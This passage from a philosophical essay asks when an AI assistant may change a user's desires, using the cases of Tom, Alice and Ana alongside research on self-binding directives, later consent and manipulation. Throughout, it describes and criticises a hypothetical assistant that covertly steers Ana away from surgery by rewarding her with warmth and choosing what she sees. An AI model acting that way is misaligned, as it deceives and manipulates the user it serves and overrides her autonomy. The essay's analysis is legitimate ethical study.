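A smaller trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, combined an app with coaching sessions by video or phone. Conscientiousness rose by 0.93 standard deviations in the coached group and did not change in the waitlist group, but only 44 of the 60 participants remained at 12 weeks.

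These methods may work even on people who haven't asked for them. SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes a later study by Hudson, which found that some traits can improve even when people did not choose to work on them. If so, the exercises that helped Tom might also work on someone like Ana, and his request matters mainly because it makes the change permissible.

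No trial seems to have tested whether people can change their personality with a language model, but several have tested coaching. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), 543 people set personal goals with one of five chatbots. Guidance and feedback helped them form better goals and plans, but did not make them more committed to those goals or more inclined to act on them. So a chatbot may help someone work out what to do without making them want it more.

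*Bloom* (2025) is closer to Tom's request. In interviews, people who had used a language-model exercise coach said they enjoyed exercise more and saw themselves more as active people, and often credited the coach's supportive tone. But the researchers concluded that personalisation by a language model may not be enough to make inactive people exercise much more in the short term. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of the research, finds mixed results overall and somewhat better ones for short-term health behaviour. Tom's assistant can therefore offer him a reasonable chance of enjoying running more, but it has little basis for promising that he will stop craving cigarettes.

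### Alice's two instructions

Suppose that on Sunday Alice tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. On Thursday night she asks it to order her a burger.

One reason to follow the Sunday instruction is that Alice gave it because she expected a temptation like Thursday's. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so they often plan to wait and then change their minds as the moment approaches. Economists model this by discounting everything that is not immediate. Suppose Alice values the pleasure of a burger at 6 and the discomfort and regret the next day at −8, and she halves the value of anything in the future. On Sunday these count as 3 and −4, so she would rather go without. On Thursday the pleasure counts as 6 and the next day still counts as −4, so she orders the burger, even though she has learned nothing new about burgers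 since Sunday.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who know they face temptation may want to bind themselves, for example by leaving their credit cards at home when they go to a casino, while people who face uncertainty do better to stay flexible so they can respond to new information. The case for flexibility supports following Alice's Thursday instruction. She may have just finished a double shift with nothing else open, or she may have decided that her rule was too strict. She is an adult ordering a legal meal, and an assistant that held her to every old instruction would not let her change her mind.

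Lang describes a similar case in which an advisor reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her principles and she denies that they are hers. The advisor may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her values, or she may be making excuses because she wants the meat. Lang suggests that the two reason through this together, with the advisor asking for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. The advisor should not veto her choice. This is sensible for a decision about vegetarianism, but Alice is hungry, and an assistant that made her justify what she eats would favour people who argue well.

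*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role instead of simply matching a user's preferences. A good human assistant given Alice's two instructions would probably remind her of what she said on Sunday, ask if she was sure, and then order the burger.

### Self-binding arrangements in psychiatry

Some people with severe mental illness make much stronger arrangements. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, a self-binding directive lets a person agree in advance to involuntary treatment in a future crisis. The person and a member of the treatment team sign it, and the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

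*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses an online survey of 932 people in the UK who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought it a good idea for a care plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 565 who gave reasons clear enough to analyse, 82% were in favour, and 89% of those supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not otherwise.

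The survey's response rate was only 5.6%, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. People were also a little less keen on it for themselves, with 69% wanting a self-binding clause in their own directive (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Still, 62% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, so many of them knew what they were agreeing to.

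Twelve percent of the 565 rejected the idea. Two-fifths of these thought their judgments when ill were still valid, and one person described mania as a happy and productive time that psychiatrists wrongly saw as destructive. Others worried that a plan would go out of date. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the survey, found that people who trusted mental health services were more interested in self-binding. This makes sense, since people who make such a plan have to rely on others to carry it out.

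The Netherlands has had a law on such directives since 2008, although few people use them. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees valued the chance to start treatment before a crisis became dangerous, and they wanted relatives involved and regular reviews of the directive's contents. The policy expert said that having a directive sometimes reassured people enough to continue treatment voluntarily.

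The arguments are weaker for people who can still make decisions when they resist. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) discuss patients who ask hospitals to detain them because they fear their own suicidal impulses. These patients usually remain competent, so detaining them after they change their minds overrides a choice that is probably autonomous. Detention may also do them little good, because people who hand over control in a crisis get less practice at coping with one.

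| What supports binding someone | Severe mania | Alice's burger |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows from experience what they will want | Often, after earlier episodes | Probably |
| They will be unable to decide competently | Often | No |
| Giving in could do serious harm | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Someone else checks the arrangement | The treatment team, and perhaps relatives | Nobody, unless Alice asks them |
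| They can revise it when they are calm | Yes, when well | Yes, if the assistant allows it |

Alice's case for binding herself is much weaker than a detained patient's, but a refusal would also restrict her much less, because she could still walk to the restaurant. So the assistant could reasonably hold her to a modest rule she set on Sunday, for example by waiting 20 minutes and then ordering the burger if she still wants it. When she sets the rule, the assistant should ask her about exceptions and how she can cancel it.

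An assistant that controlled Alice's bank card and front door would need a far better reason to refuse her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that an AI, unlike a person, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided its user cannot switch it off. Losing the ability to switch off her assistant would be much worse for Alice than eating a burger.

Her Sunday instruction is also about what the assistant does, not what she wants, so it doesn't permit the assistant to make her dislike burgers. Tom did ask for new desires, but if he says in the third week that he wants to stop, the assistant should stop, even if he told it at the start to ignore such a request. Otherwise it would be changing a competent adult's desires against his present will. He could instead ask it beforehand to remind him once of his reasons for quitting.

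### When the assistant has influenced the request

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems learn which changes users want in their own preferences. If a system could predict that a recommendation would change someone's tastes, it could first ask whether they minded, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who had watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether they wanted to be a fan.

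Applied to conversational AI, this would protect Ana for now, since she has never asked to want less and would probably say no if asked. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change a user's meta-preferences and then get permission for the change itself. Ana's assistant might spend months praising people who had made peace with modest lives, until she asked for help to become less ambitious. The assistant would then have her consent, and could even tell her accurately what to expect.

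Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could change them. Until this is known, an assistant should consider how a request arose as well as its content. Tom may have tried to give up smoking twice before he ever used an assistant, and his wife may be able to confirm it. If Ana's wish to want less first appeared after months of talking to her assistant, she should discuss it with someone else before the assistant acts on it, preferably someone who has read the conversations.

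## Judging a change by the later self's approval

Ana has not asked for new desires, but her assistant's developer might defend the steering by predicting that she will be glad of it. Parents make the same prediction to children who hate practising the piano, and they are often right. However, Ana will be judging the steering by desires that the assistant has already changed. This weakens the defence's appeal, which is that it seems to leave the verdict to her rather than the company.

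### Later thanks from children and patients

In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of them. He calls this later approval "future-oriented consent". Parents already have the power to restrict their children because young children cannot yet make fully rational decisions, and Dworkin offers future-oriented consent as a limit on that power. A mother who can't imagine her son ever seeing the point of a rule has a reason to drop it, but it doesn't follow that she may do anything he will eventually welcome.

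Dworkin is wary of treating adults in the same way. He thinks it is too easy to tell ourselves that people would agree with us if they were rational, so we aren't really opposing their will. He asks which restrictions fully rational adults would accept in advance, as insurance against their own mistakes. Even then, he wants the authorities to prove their case and use the least restrictive means. Ana's assistant would fail this last condition, since it could have told her the odds instead.

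Carter (1976) argued in *Justifying Paternalism* that paternalism is justified if and only if it meets a condition based on consent. On her account, the consent can come after the interference, and it can be enough that the person would consent if asked. Critics objected that nobody can consent to something that has already happened.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consenting to something roughly means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this afterwards. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had no particular wish to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind.

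Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be glad he threw it and still demand that he pay for it. Ana might likewise be glad of her quieter life and still think the assistant wronged her. A survey that measured only her happiness with the outcome would miss that complaint.

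The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied the idea to patients in *Mental Health and Law* (1975), which is discussed in *Book Reviews*. His "Thank You Theory of Civil Commitment" concerns people with a serious, reliably diagnosed illness who are not competent when they refuse treatment. Stone asks whether a reasonable person in the patient's condition would give up some freedom, in that hospital, for treatment with a known range of results. Despite the theory's name, this test does not depend on whether the patient is later grateful.

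Many patients admitted to hospital against their will do not later think the admission was justified. In a 2009 study, the psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and colleagues looked at 1,570 involuntary patients in English hospitals. They interviewed about half within a week of admission and managed to interview 51% of that half again a year later. Of those they reached, 40% thought their admission had been justified.

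Priebe's group found more approval in a study of 11 European countries, published in 2010. The group started with 2,326 patients and interviewed 1,809 of them again after one month and 1,613 after three months. The share who thought their admission had been right ranged by country from 39% to 71% after one month and from 46% to 86% after three.

The English figure is very uncertain because the one-year interviews covered only about a quarter of the people admitted. If all the others disapproved, the true approval rate was about 10%, and if they all approved, it was about 85%. People who feel that a hospital wronged them may well avoid its researchers, so the rate among those who stayed in the study is probably higher than the true rate. A doctor who tells a patient "you'll thank me" is often wrong.

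### Approval that the method produces

A higher rate of later approval would not necessarily be a better sign. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient will endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can justify the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have treated her.

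A rule that allows changing a person's desires if the person will approve afterwards is circular when the method of change can also create the approval. The rule then permits every change the method can produce, whether it makes a gambler want to save or a surgeon want to be a servant. An honest conversation might fail the test, because the person could remain unconvinced. The rule therefore favours the methods that leave people least able to object.

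A person's later approval is weaker evidence that a change was good for them if the method used also makes people approve of bad changes. Suppose, for illustration, that half the changes an assistant might make are good for people. If 90% of people later approve of a good change and 30% approve of a bad one, a person's approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 75%. If the method is so strong that 99% approve of good and bad changes alike, the chance stays at 50%, even when the approval is sincere. For the same reason, it is risky to train an AI on objectives that score it by people's final approval.

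Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Every value has some cause, and a patient might come to hold new values for which she can give good reasons. Parents shape children's interests without asking them, and we don't usually think this discredits an adult's love of music. Howard thinks it matters whether the treatment implanted the approval itself or started a development that led the person to approve.

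Chwang similarly holds that if a person had an opinion before the brainwashing, it should count for more than the later one. Young children often had no earlier opinion, so for them Chwang looks at how the approval came about and discounts it if the cause bypassed their rational faculties. He admits that he leaves the details vague. He also points out that a brainwasher could just as easily produce consent beforehand, yet nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless.

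These replies allow some later approval to count, but not to settle the matter alone. To know whether Ana's thanks count, we first have to know whether the assistant changed her mind in an acceptable way, and knowing that would already give us most of the answer.

### Being glad for reasons that did not exist before

Expecting to be glad about a choice can be a bad reason to make it, even without manipulation. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She expected to be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a reason to work. She thinks this was good reasoning because working was the better option, and that was why she would be glad.

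She then imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. At present she doesn't mind what others might call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value these traits. She would be glad she had joined, but she denies that this gives her a good reason to join now.

Harman thinks the mistake is to rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be less informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom we love and what we are like, and these change.

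Her main example is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear speech. If they decide against it, they will love the man he becomes, whose character his deafness helped to form, and be glad they didn't change him. As with the girl who has a baby at 14, Harman finds this gladness reasonable but thinks the other choice would have been better. Howard rejects the assumption that being deaf is worse, but agrees that the predicted gladness can't settle the question, since the son would probably be glad whichever option his parents chose.

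Asking which choice a person would be more glad of is not a reliable way to break such ties. Harman gives the example of a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, but once it was born, she could not bear the thought of it not existing. If she had no fifth child, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. She would therefore be more glad of the worse decision.

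Harman still regards future gladness as a good reason in ordinary cases. But it loses its force if it will be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It also loses force if it will come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Ana's gladness could easily come from this inability, like that of the former smoker who can't imagine being anyone else. It would then be very weak evidence about whether the assistant should have steered her.

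Howard trusts such predictions less than Harman does, and wants to know how the person would feel under every option. Her example is an old French clown of the Fratellini family, who said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this, but he should also have seen that his son might just be making the best of having fewer options. If he had left the boy's legs alone, his son would have been glad of that too, and there would have been no such reason to distrust his gladness.

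This comparison gives the right answer about the clown, but it might favour steering Ana. If the assistant leaves her alone, she has an 80% chance of failing to become a surgeon, and after years of rejections she may well wish that someone had talked her out of trying. But Howard is writing about parents, who already have the authority to decide for their children, and nobody has given the assistant that authority over Ana.

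### A standard that changes with the person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that this standard works well for a smoker who has long wanted to quit, does so after seeing graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, and is glad. Tom's case is similar, because he wants the change beforehand and will probably welcome it afterwards.

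The standard is less helpful when the nudge creates the preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, an employer enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. She would have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if the employer had enrolled her in that instead. Both nudges meet the standard, so Sunstein thinks the employer has to consider directly which plan would make her better off. As a darker example, he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

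Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions about life-changing experiences. The standard relies on the chooser's own judgment, but such an experience changes the chooser, who might be happy with either outcome. Both lives then meet the standard, as Parfit's evening at home and his evening at the party both do, and the standard gives no way to rank them. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct measure of welfare might rank them, although it is a serious question whether such different lives can be compared.

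One fix is to accept a change only if the person favoured it beforehand and was also glad of it afterwards. This would protect Ana as she is now and rule out Rawls's psychiatrist. But Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that it permits too much.

He imagines two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child, and he assigns numbers to how much each values the two possible lives:

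| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either person doesn't adopt, their values don't change. The happy parent would rather remain child-free but would love being a parent. The unhappy parent slightly prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a government that nudged this person towards it would pass both halves of the repaired test. But the nudge would replace a life the person would value at 120 while living it with one they would value at only 12. The child-free life would be much better, even with mild regret about never having had a child.

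The two questions miss this because, like the weaker rule that Bricker tested on the case of the willing slave, they concern only which life the person ranks higher at the time.

### Pettigrew's weighted test

Pettigrew also asks whether the person approves of a nudge both before and after it, but changes how they should judge it. In his view, someone making a decision acts on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a government acts for its citizens. They should therefore value each possible life by the weighted average of how much their different selves would value it if they lived it. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both times.

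Suppose the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for one-quarter. For the happy parent, the results are:

- Parenthood: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38
- Remaining child-free: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

For the unhappy parent, they are:

- Parenthood: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99
- Remaining child-free: ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

The test therefore rightly forbids nudging the unhappy parent. It permits nudging the happy one, because the result is the same afterwards as long as the later self gives more weight to itself than to the earlier self.

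This second verdict is awkward because Pettigrew first introduces the happy parent as someone it seems wrong to nudge. He now accepts the nudge because the future self's enthusiasm outweighs the present self's reluctance. With these numbers, the person could prevent the nudge only by giving their present self about 97% of the weight.

The test has a more serious problem if someone can control the later values. Let *v* be how much the happy parent will value parenthood after adopting. The first half of the test requires ¾ × 8 + ¼ × *v* to be more than 12, so any *v* above 24 passes. If the later self also gives itself three-quarters of the weight, the second half requires only a *v* above about 13. Anyone who could set *v* at 25 could therefore make the change pass both halves. Giving the present self more weight raises the threshold, to 48 if it counts for 90% and to 408 if it counts for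 99%. But this stops a powerful reshaper only if there is a limit to how much anyone can value a life.

An assistant might make its steering permissible just by steering harder, as the earlier figures for Ana show. By her present wish, keeping her ambition scores −6 and the quieter life scores −10. After the steering, she would want the quieter life with a strength of 6 and score it at 5.4. The weighted score is ¾ × −10 + ¼ × 5.4 = −6.15, which is just below −6, so the steering fails. But if the assistant makes her want the quieter life with a strength of 7, her later score rises to 6.3 and the weighted score to about −5.9, so the steering passes.

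Pettigrew could fairly reply that he designed the test for nudges. Someone who nudges a person towards adoption can only try to predict how much that person will love the child, since that love comes from years of living with the child and not from the nudger's choice. This reply may save the test for nudges, but it means that an AI developer who can adjust what a person later values should not use the test.

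Pettigrew could also let people give less weight to a self that someone else has manufactured. His theory already permits them to give less weight to future selves in whom they don't recognise themselves, and no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. But wanting a quieter life is not abhorrent, so Ana would have to give that future self some weight. To exclude it because of how it came about, he would need a separate account of which influences are acceptable.

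His most promising reply comes from his discussion of people who have not yet decided how much weight to give their future selves. He thinks it would be wrong for a government to nudge such a person into parenthood if, on reflection, they would have chosen weights that favoured remaining child-free. He compares this to party propaganda in schools, and suggests the objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day could well be such an actor.

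As it stands, though, the objection does not cover people whose weights would favour the change, and a reshaper can make the weights favour it by making the later self value it more. Pettigrew would have to extend the objection to forbid powerful actors from setting the values by which people will later judge them. That seems right, but it would limit what the powerful may do, and the person's approval would no longer decide whether the change is permissible.

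### When later approval is better evidence

Later approval can still be evidence, and it is more convincing if it lasts after the influence has stopped. If Ana is still content a year after she last used the assistant, her opinion no longer depends on its daily encouragement. People can also be grateful for a change at first and regret it later, so a single survey at the end of a programme is a poor guide. But lasting approval may only mean that the change was thorough, as with the old clown who was still blessing his father decades later.

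It also matters whether the person could have withheld approval. One way to check is to see whether other people who went through the same process withheld theirs. In the English study, most of the patients the researchers reached after a year did not think their admission was justified, so treatment had not made approval automatic. This makes the approval of the other 40% more informative. If an assistant had steered a thousand people away from their ambitions and all of them thanked it, we should be more worried than if 300 had complained. The developer would also have to tell them about the steering before asking whether they approved, since they couldn't object to it without knowing about it.

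The developer could also consult people the assistant has not changed. It could show Ana's conversations to other applicants with similar odds and ask whether they would want the same treatment. It could also ask people who kept trying, including those who failed, whether they wish someone had steered them away. If most of them said yes, Ana's own approval would be easier to believe. Their views would count for less if the change had taught her something they could not know, as becoming a parent may do. But Ana had no such experience, and anyone who has read the conversations can see how the assistant steered her.

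Tom would probably do well by all these measures. He could stop using the assistant for six months and see whether he still enjoyed running, and many people who never smoked would agree that he was better off. He would also be free to say that he hated running and missed his cigarettes, as some people who try to quit do.

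## Choosing a method that leaves the person in charge

Ana might have lost interest in surgery after spending two weeks on a surgical ward. She would then want the same quieter life that her assistant steered her towards, but few people would think the hospital had wronged her. If so, the same change in someone's desires can be acceptable or wrong depending on how it happens, and a developer has to judge the method as well as the result.

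### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented an example that shows why it might matter how a person's desires are changed. Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. Ann works very hard, and she became that way through her own choices. Beth works less because she enjoys the rest of her life, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin it. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now loves long days in the office, and when she reflects on her life, she approves of it, just as Ann approves of hers.

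Such pairs are awkward for anyone who thinks autonomy depends only on a person's present state of mind, as Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*. They must either find some present difference between the two women or conclude that Beth governs her own life as much as Ann does. Frankfurt seems to accept that conclusion about cases like this. Weimer rejects it and thinks we also have to look at how a person's values formed.

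On Mele's account, a person is under a kind of compulsion if she acquired a value in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind and, as a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it. Beth seems to meet both conditions. Ana's case is less clear, because reading her old conversations might bring her ambition back. But Mele presents the conditions as sufficient for compulsion, not necessary, so Ana's failure to meet them would not clear her assistant.

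Freely choosing a desire does not guarantee control over it either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but cannot get rid of the craving. Mele and Weimer both think she no longer controls whether she keeps the desire, although she chose to acquire it. Tom's assistant should therefore check later whether he could still give up running. If missing a run makes him wretched, he may have replaced one craving with another.

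Few of us could trace where all our tastes came from, so it would be unreasonable to accept only desires with a good history. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, similarly asks whether responsible people must have a certain kind of history or must merely lack certain kinds, given that we can imagine an adult who came into existence a moment ago. The second requirement is more practical for an AI developer, which cannot check how Ana came to want to be a surgeon but can make sure that its own product doesn't treat her as the dean treated Beth.

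### Whether means matter apart from their effects

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Neil Levy defends a "parity principle", which holds that the means of changing a mind matter morally only for their effects on the person. On this view, a pill is no worse than a conversation with the same effects. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities. They think the person has less control over the resulting states, and that those states reflect less of who the person is.

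Levy is right that acting on the brain is not the problem in itself. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, think that means can matter, but they agree with Bublitz that talking therapy, drugs and brain stimulation all begin with a physical process in the brain. A method that uses only words can also be worse than a drug. Suppose Tom's doctor offers him a tablet that dulls his craving for cigarettes, and he takes it knowing what it does. Most of us would prefer that to an assistant getting the same result by bringing up his father's death, unasked, whenever he mentions smoking.

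The parity principle goes wrong only if we count too few effects. If the only effect that matters is what Beth ends up wanting, the dean did nothing worse than a persuasive colleague might. But if a colleague had persuaded her, she would know why she had changed, and she could have stopped listening halfway through. To leave her in the same state of mind by brainwashing, the dean would have to implant memories of a conversation that never happened. Once we count what people know about a change and how far they could have resisted it, Levy and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because both can ask how much control a method leaves the person.

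Focquaert and Schermer distinguish active methods, which need the person's own effort, from passive ones, which don't. They allow passive methods with safeguards, including a warning beforehand and counselling afterwards. In a reply to Elisabeth Shaw, Schermer and Focquaert (2015) also discuss whether passive methods are worse when their effects are sudden. They may well be, since a person has more chance to notice and resist a change that takes months.

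Gaus, in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, objects that such participation is "either rare or worthless". Effort alone certainly does little to show that a person is in charge of the change, because a cult recruit who chants for hours is also working hard at his own conversion.

### Being able to judge the change

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing improves a person's life unless the person endorses it. To keep people from imposing a way of life and then producing the endorsement with drugs or fear, he added that an endorsement counts only if the method used to get it left the person able to reflect on whether the change was good. He also required any compulsion to be brief and limited enough that it would not narrow the person's choices much if the endorsement never came.

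*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls Dworkin's limits on endorsement arbitrary and points out that people hold many convictions without much reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson is also more favourable to compulsion. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, quotes his suggestion that compulsion might push someone who would otherwise have drifted from one goal to another into a way of life she comes to affirm. That may sometimes happen, but Dworkin's limit on methods is not arbitrary, because an endorsement is poor evidence if the method left the person unable to refuse it.

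The condition handles some cults well. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz discusses several men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration because it fit their beliefs. Metz argues that cults can undermine or destroy a member's sense of self and competence as an agent. If this happened to these men, their agreement counts for little.

Beth is a harder case because the brainwashers left her reasoning intact. Weimer points out that a manipulator can make new values so central to someone's identity that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them. If Dworkin's condition protects only the general ability to reflect, Beth's approval counts. To exclude it, we must also require the method to leave alone some of the standards the person would use to judge the change. Tom can judge his new taste for running by its effects on his health and his marriage, provided the assistant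 hasn't also changed how much he cares about those.

### What makes influence manipulative

1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which works by threats. Common kinds of manipulation include deceiving people and playing on their emotions, and Kantians object that this treats a person as a mere means. Nudging may also be a kind of manipulation.

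Ana's assistant plays on her emotions by responding more warmly when she mentions another career, and it hides why, though it makes no threats and says nothing false. Sládeček thinks the state may influence what people value if it avoids manipulation and deceit, so that a person can say that new evidence changed her mind. Ana might say that new evidence changed her mind about surgery, but she would be partly wrong, because the assistant's tone also influenced her.

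It also matters who exerts the influence. Sládeček discusses Thomas Hurka's example of a philosopher whose wife forces or tricks him into reading philosophy instead of watching television. He might accept this from her, but he would object if the police came to turn it off. An assistant may talk like a member of the family, but a company runs it for millions of people, and Ana has not given that company the permission she might give a husband.

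In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer distinguishes giving people particular motives from helping them reach morally correct ones more reliably on their own. Drawing on Mill, he argues that the value of disagreement counts against giving people particular motives on a large scale. If one assistant talked thousands of people out of risky careers, fewer people would be left to make the case for taking the risk.

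### Legitimate value change

Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. She asks how far the person determined the process and how far they could slow, stop or redirect it.

In each of Ammann's three examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley's recommender system keeps offering jazz videos until Finley is obsessed with the music. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the company had commercial reasons for showing them and such feeds can become compulsive. Finley could at least see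 that the videos were about jazz, whereas Ana cannot see where her assistant is leading her.

Ammann also warns that an AI can do wrong by blocking legitimate change. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which explicit measures narrow what people pay attention to. Students who concentrate on their grades, for example, may lose sight of the curiosity that grades don't measure. In another of her examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit the values it attributes to him, he is less likely to discover something he would value for new reasons. Leila's assistant could make the same mistake by recording that she has no interest in education and never mentioning a course again.

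A reader of Ammann's account objected that some worthwhile changes may be dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. A person might choose such a change knowing that they could not correct it once it had begun. Ammann agreed that people may sometimes be better off if they can commit themselves for a time. She accepts that her standard will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful, because she thinks abandoning the standard would risk far worse outcomes.

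Her reply gives a reason for caution but doesn't settle what to do when someone asks an assistant to hold them to an instruction. Self-determination supports both the original instruction and the person's later wish to stop, so it helps to ask when they would get control back. Someone crossing the bridge regains it on the other side, but the addiction specialist may never regain it. Tom could reasonably ask his assistant to ignore his grumbling until the end of today's run, but not until he has become someone who no longer grumbles.

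### Comparing six methods

The table runs roughly from methods that leave the person most in charge to those that leave them least.

| Method | Would it still work if disclosed? | Can the person stop it? | Does it answer to counter-argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Yes, if the reasons are good | Yes, by ending the conversation | Yes |
| Arranging new experiences | Usually | Yes, if they are free to leave | Partly, since they can object to what they experienced |
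| Praise and repetition | Often, though praise may lose its effect if it seems insincere | Only if they notice it | Very little |
| Choosing what the person sees | Less well, if they then look for the rest | Only if they can change the selection | Only if they know what is missing |
| Exploiting weak moments | Sometimes | Not easily at the time | Hardly at all |
| Direct alteration of the brain | Usually | It depends on the drug or device | No |

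A method that still works when disclosed can be unfair if it is too strong to resist. An electrode can change a person's desires even when they know all about it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that warning people about biased writing assistants did not reduce the assistants' influence.

Disclosure can also come too late. The philosopher John Christman proposes asking whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude after reflecting on how it arose. Weimer objects that the answer depends on the person's present state of mind, which the influence may already have changed, so Beth might read the dean's file and be delighted. An assistant should therefore explain its method before using it.

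How much control a person keeps depends largely on how an assistant uses each method. Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out clients' own reasons for change, combines reasons with selective encouragement. New experiences can leave people very free. In one of Sládeček's examples, a public body builds running paths where nobody yet jogs, and people who would rather stay on the sofa still can. An assistant has to choose what people see because every answer leaves something out, but it can tell them what it left out and willingly provide it when they ask.

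Even an assistant that gives good reasons can influence a person unfairly in a weak moment. Suppose Ana has just failed a practice exam, and at midnight the assistant suggests she consider an easier career. She might have a good answer in the morning, but she is too tired and upset to think of it now. Researchers have proposed formal limits on how far an AI may influence people, but a limit on the size of a change would miss this problem, because a small push at midnight can be less fair than a large change brought about by argument.

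### What Tom's and Ana's assistants should do

Tom's assistant will need to do more than give him reasons. It could suggest a slow run with a friend on a flat route, praise him when he improves and, if he agrees, keep pictures of cigarettes out of what it shows him. He would know about all of this and could stop any of it. He can't rebut most of these methods as he could an argument, but that matters less because he chose the aim and can still say that running hurts his knees. His request would not justify using a method he couldn't stop. If the assistant thinks a reminder would help him when he is low, it should ask him on a good day whether he wants one.

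Ana's assistant chose what she saw and used warmth as a reward. If it had told her at the start of each conversation that it was trying to put her off surgery, she would probably have discounted its enthusiasm for other careers and asked what surgeons love about their work. She could have closed the app at any time, but she had no reason to because she didn't know what it was doing, and its tone of voice gave her no argument to answer.

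The assistant could have told her the odds and explained why it thought she would be happier doing something else. It could also have helped her arrange to shadow a surgeon through an operation and a night shift, then asked what she thought. This open approach would probably change fewer minds than secret steering. If the assistant's prediction is right, some people will be less happy as a result, but they will have chosen to keep trying after hearing all its reasons against it.

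## Learning from counselling that steers people towards change

Ana's assistant responded warmly when she talked about other careers and briefly when she talked about surgery. Some counsellors learn to do something similar on purpose, mostly with people who drink, smoke or take drugs, using a method called motivational interviewing. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and then developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It steers people by conversation alone and is probably the closest human precedent for what a conversational AI could do. Its inventors have spent decades working out when such steering is permissible.

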